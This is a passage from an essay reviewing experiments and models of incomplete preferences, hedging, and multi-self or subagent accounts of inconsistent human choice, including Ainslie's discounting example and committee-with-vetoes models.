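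Nielsen and Rigotti also had everyone answer the same questions without the option of indifference or "I don't know". Circular choices became much more common, and gaps and indifference explained about a third of them. People also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when they could decline to choose. The researchers count any reversal as a sign of an unstated gap, and by that measure 95% of subjects had at least one. This figure is weak evidence, because if people had no gaps and just made mistakes 14% of the time, over 99% of them would reverse at least one preference in 45. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people most often said they didn't know, which is stronger evidence, though difficult questions may also produce more mistakes.

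### Mixing and hedging

People who can't rank two options might also be willing to let chance decide. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let people mix between a lottery with known odds and a bet on a ball from an urn with unknown contents. About half of the participants made choices that conflict with complete preferences, assuming a limited version of the independence axiom. The researchers then measured how much these people would pay to mix. Someone who values hedging should pay something, while someone who merely can't rank the options has no reason to. About half of this group fitted incomplete preferences, a third fitted a liking for randomising, and the rest fitted both. Further experiments ruled out other explanations, including mistakes and regret aversion.

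In *Difficult Decisions* (2025), Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's method because honest answers aren't guaranteed to pay best, and because subjects who wanted to randomise couldn't teach the algorithm to do so. In their own experiment, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could choose the chance of backing each shape. For each bet, they also stated what known chance of winning the same prize would be equally good, giving either one figure or a range. If a randomly drawn lottery's chance of winning fell inside the range, they received the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

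A taste for hedging may not be enough to explain the ranges people give. Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes and divides her bet equally between them. If the lottery offers a 54% chance, her range gives her an even mixture of the lottery and the bet on the left shape. With complete preferences, she must like this mixture at least as much as the plain lottery, since she could have chosen a range that gave her the lottery. The mixture has a 77% chance of winning if the left shape is larger and a 27% chance if the right one is. The same mixture with a bet on the right shape swaps these figures. If she also likes to hedge and her preferences are transitive, an even mixture of the two mixtures must be at least as good as the 54% lottery, but it wins only 52% of the time, whichever shape is larger. Halevy and colleagues show that even weaker assumptions rule out her answers.

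Subjects divided their bets in 63% of rounds. Of these rounds, 32% fitted indifference, 38% a taste for hedging, and 30% neither. Halevy and colleagues take the 30% as a minimum for the share explained by incomplete preferences. Gaps in preferences were more common when the shapes had more dimensions to compare. Subjects were about equally good at identifying the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles, but they gave a range for at least one bet in 32% of rounds with squares and 54% of rounds with rectangles.

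Proportional control predicts a different kind of mixing. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in the left shape should divide the bet 70/30, even if she is sure that 0.7 is right. Subjects gave two exact figures and then departed from expected utility theory, as such a split would require, in only about 6% of rounds. In about half of all rounds, they were either certain of the answer or put both bets at exactly 50%. The rule describes people better when they predict a long series of random events. If a light flashes on the left 70% of the time, people often guess left about 70% of the time.

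The experiment with shapes had no status quo, so Halevy and colleagues adapted Bewley's rule by assuming that people randomise when they can't rank the bets. They think this model fits the data better than standard models with complete preferences. But a person with the same gap would keep her mug in one experiment and divide her bet in another, so the gap alone isn't enough to predict what she will do.

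### How many selves can explain anything

Some economists model inconsistent choices as the work of several selves, each with its own complete ranking. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler, in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), require only that at least one self ranks the chosen option first among those available each time. They show that with n options, n − 1 selves can explain any choices.

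To prove this, let z be an option that the person doesn't choose when everything is available. For each other option y, suppose she has a self that ranks y first and z second. If she chooses y from some menu, the self that ranks y first would choose it too. If she chooses z, the menu must lack some other option, and the self that ranks the missing option first would also choose z, its second choice.

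Two selves are therefore enough to explain any choices among three careers. Suppose the musician chooses law when all three are available. One self could rank law first, the orchestra second and teaching third, and the other could have the reverse ranking. Whichever of two careers she chooses, one of these selves prefers it. If we only see her choose between pairs, two selves with opposite rankings can explain all her choices, however many options there are.

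The model becomes testable if we limit the number of selves and watch people choose from larger menus. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and two selves can explain fewer than one in 10^370 of the possible patterns of choice from them. Few experiments cover nearly that many menus.

Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen, in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (2014), let every self take part in every choice. If a person added up her selves' fixed utilities, she would choose like a single utility maximiser, however many selves she had, so Ambrus and Rozen allow the way she combines utilities to depend on the menu. They count the inconsistencies in her choices across menus, such as when removing an option she didn't choose changes what she picks. If rescaling all the utilities doesn't affect her choices, five selves for each inconsistency are almost always enough to account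 for what she chooses. The model can therefore fit very inconsistent behaviour, but only by adding more selves.

Indifference can become an equally empty explanation. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes a 1959 warning by Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". One remedy is to observe indifference directly, as Gerasimou did in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021) by letting 138 people pick more than one item from each of 50 menus. Most came close to maximising a single utility function, typically with more than three cases of real indifference. Some behaviour that looks like conflict between subagents may therefore be indifference in a single agent.

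### Successive selves and competing motives

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), describes a conflict between selves that take turns. He argues that people and animals value a future reward roughly in proportion to its size divided by 1 + k × delay, where k measures impatience. Suppose an evening of television is worth 60 to the musician, practising instead would bring her 100 the next day, and k is 1 per day. A day before that evening, she values television at 30 and practice at about 33, so she intends to practise. When the evening comes, television is worth 60 to her and practice only 50, so she watches television.

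In Ainslie's account, tonight's self can't command tomorrow's, but it can set a precedent. If she believes that her choice tonight will decide what she does on the following nights too, she compares whole series of rewards:

| Consecutive nights decided together | Value of television | Value of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 83 |
| 3 | 110 | 108 |
| 4 | 125 | 128 |

She practises when four nights are at stake. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each self cooperates because a lapse would make later selves expect more lapses. The comparison also explains why she looks for excuses, since a lapse on her birthday need not count as a precedent. Unlike the members of the committee with vetoes, these selves never have to agree at the same moment.

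In his essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, Kaj Sotala describes subagents that compete for attention and control. He draws partly on Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy in which some parts of a person try to keep painful memories out of awareness. He thinks some subagents gain power when a person is afraid or aroused, and that one purpose of ethical principles is to stop a temporarily powerful subagent from doing things the others will undo as soon as the balance shifts. He accepts that subagents may just be competing habits, or one process acting on contradictory beliefs, and says he doesn't know how to test which is right.

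Instead of having vetoes, competing subagents could pull against each other as in a tug-of-war, with the stronger side winning. If the musician's wishes for security and for music pulled with constant strength, any raise in the lawyer's salary would break a tie between them, so a steady tug-of-war can't explain her preference gap. If the pulls varied with her mood, she would choose law on some days and the orchestra on others, whereas with vetoes she would always refuse to switch. Asking her repeatedly could distinguish the two explanations. John Wentworth has agreed that the structure in which subagents interact matters more than the subagents themselves. He suggests that human subagents usually have vetoes only over decisions that directly affect what they care about, as when people refuse to trade one sacred value for another.

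*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a 2026 proposal, suggests that preferences compete by salience, meaning how consistently they come up in a person's thinking. For example, Bob wants to be a good vegan and a good family member. Only his veganism matters while he shops, but the two preferences conflict when his family cooks chicken for Christmas dinner. If he eats it, he may feel guilty for days, and the guilt keeps his veganism in mind until he donates to an animal charity. The proposal treats this as the losing preference regaining power. It has no formal model or data yet. Testing it would require measuring salience before Bob chooses, because otherwise we could always say that the winning preference was the more salient one.

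### When a subagent adds an explanation

Some indecision may come from vague desires rather than from several precise ones. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, imagines a person who wants a tasteful flat. Replacing one ornate golden door handle never seems to make a tasteless flat tasteful, so she may be indifferent to each replacement in a long series and yet prefer the last flat to the first. A committee whose members each draw a precise line at a different door handle wouldn't reproduce this indifference. At each step, one member would favour the change and none would object, so the committee would prefer each change.

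Thoma also endorses a criticism of economists who look for an "inner rational agent" behind inconsistent choices. She argues that people's desires may not determine how to make their preferences precise, so there may be no fact about what they really prefer until they do so. Describing a person as a committee means assuming several hidden rankings instead of one, and a person with vague desires may not have any.

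Subagents explain a choice best when we can identify them, and the rule they follow, before the person chooses. May's three attributes predict the direction in which preferences will circle, and Ainslie's formula predicts when someone will abandon a plan. A committee with vetoes explains how someone can have no preference between two options, even after one is slightly improved, without making circular choices. But if the only evidence for a veto is that a person declined to swap, the veto just redescribes her refusal, which loss aversion or vagueness could explain equally well.

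Even the successful predictions depend on different rules. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both preference gaps and circular choices in the same data. Majority voting explains only the circular choices, and vetoes explain only the gaps. A model that allows both is possible in principle, but according to the paper, nobody has yet developed one in the standard form for choices under risk and tested it.
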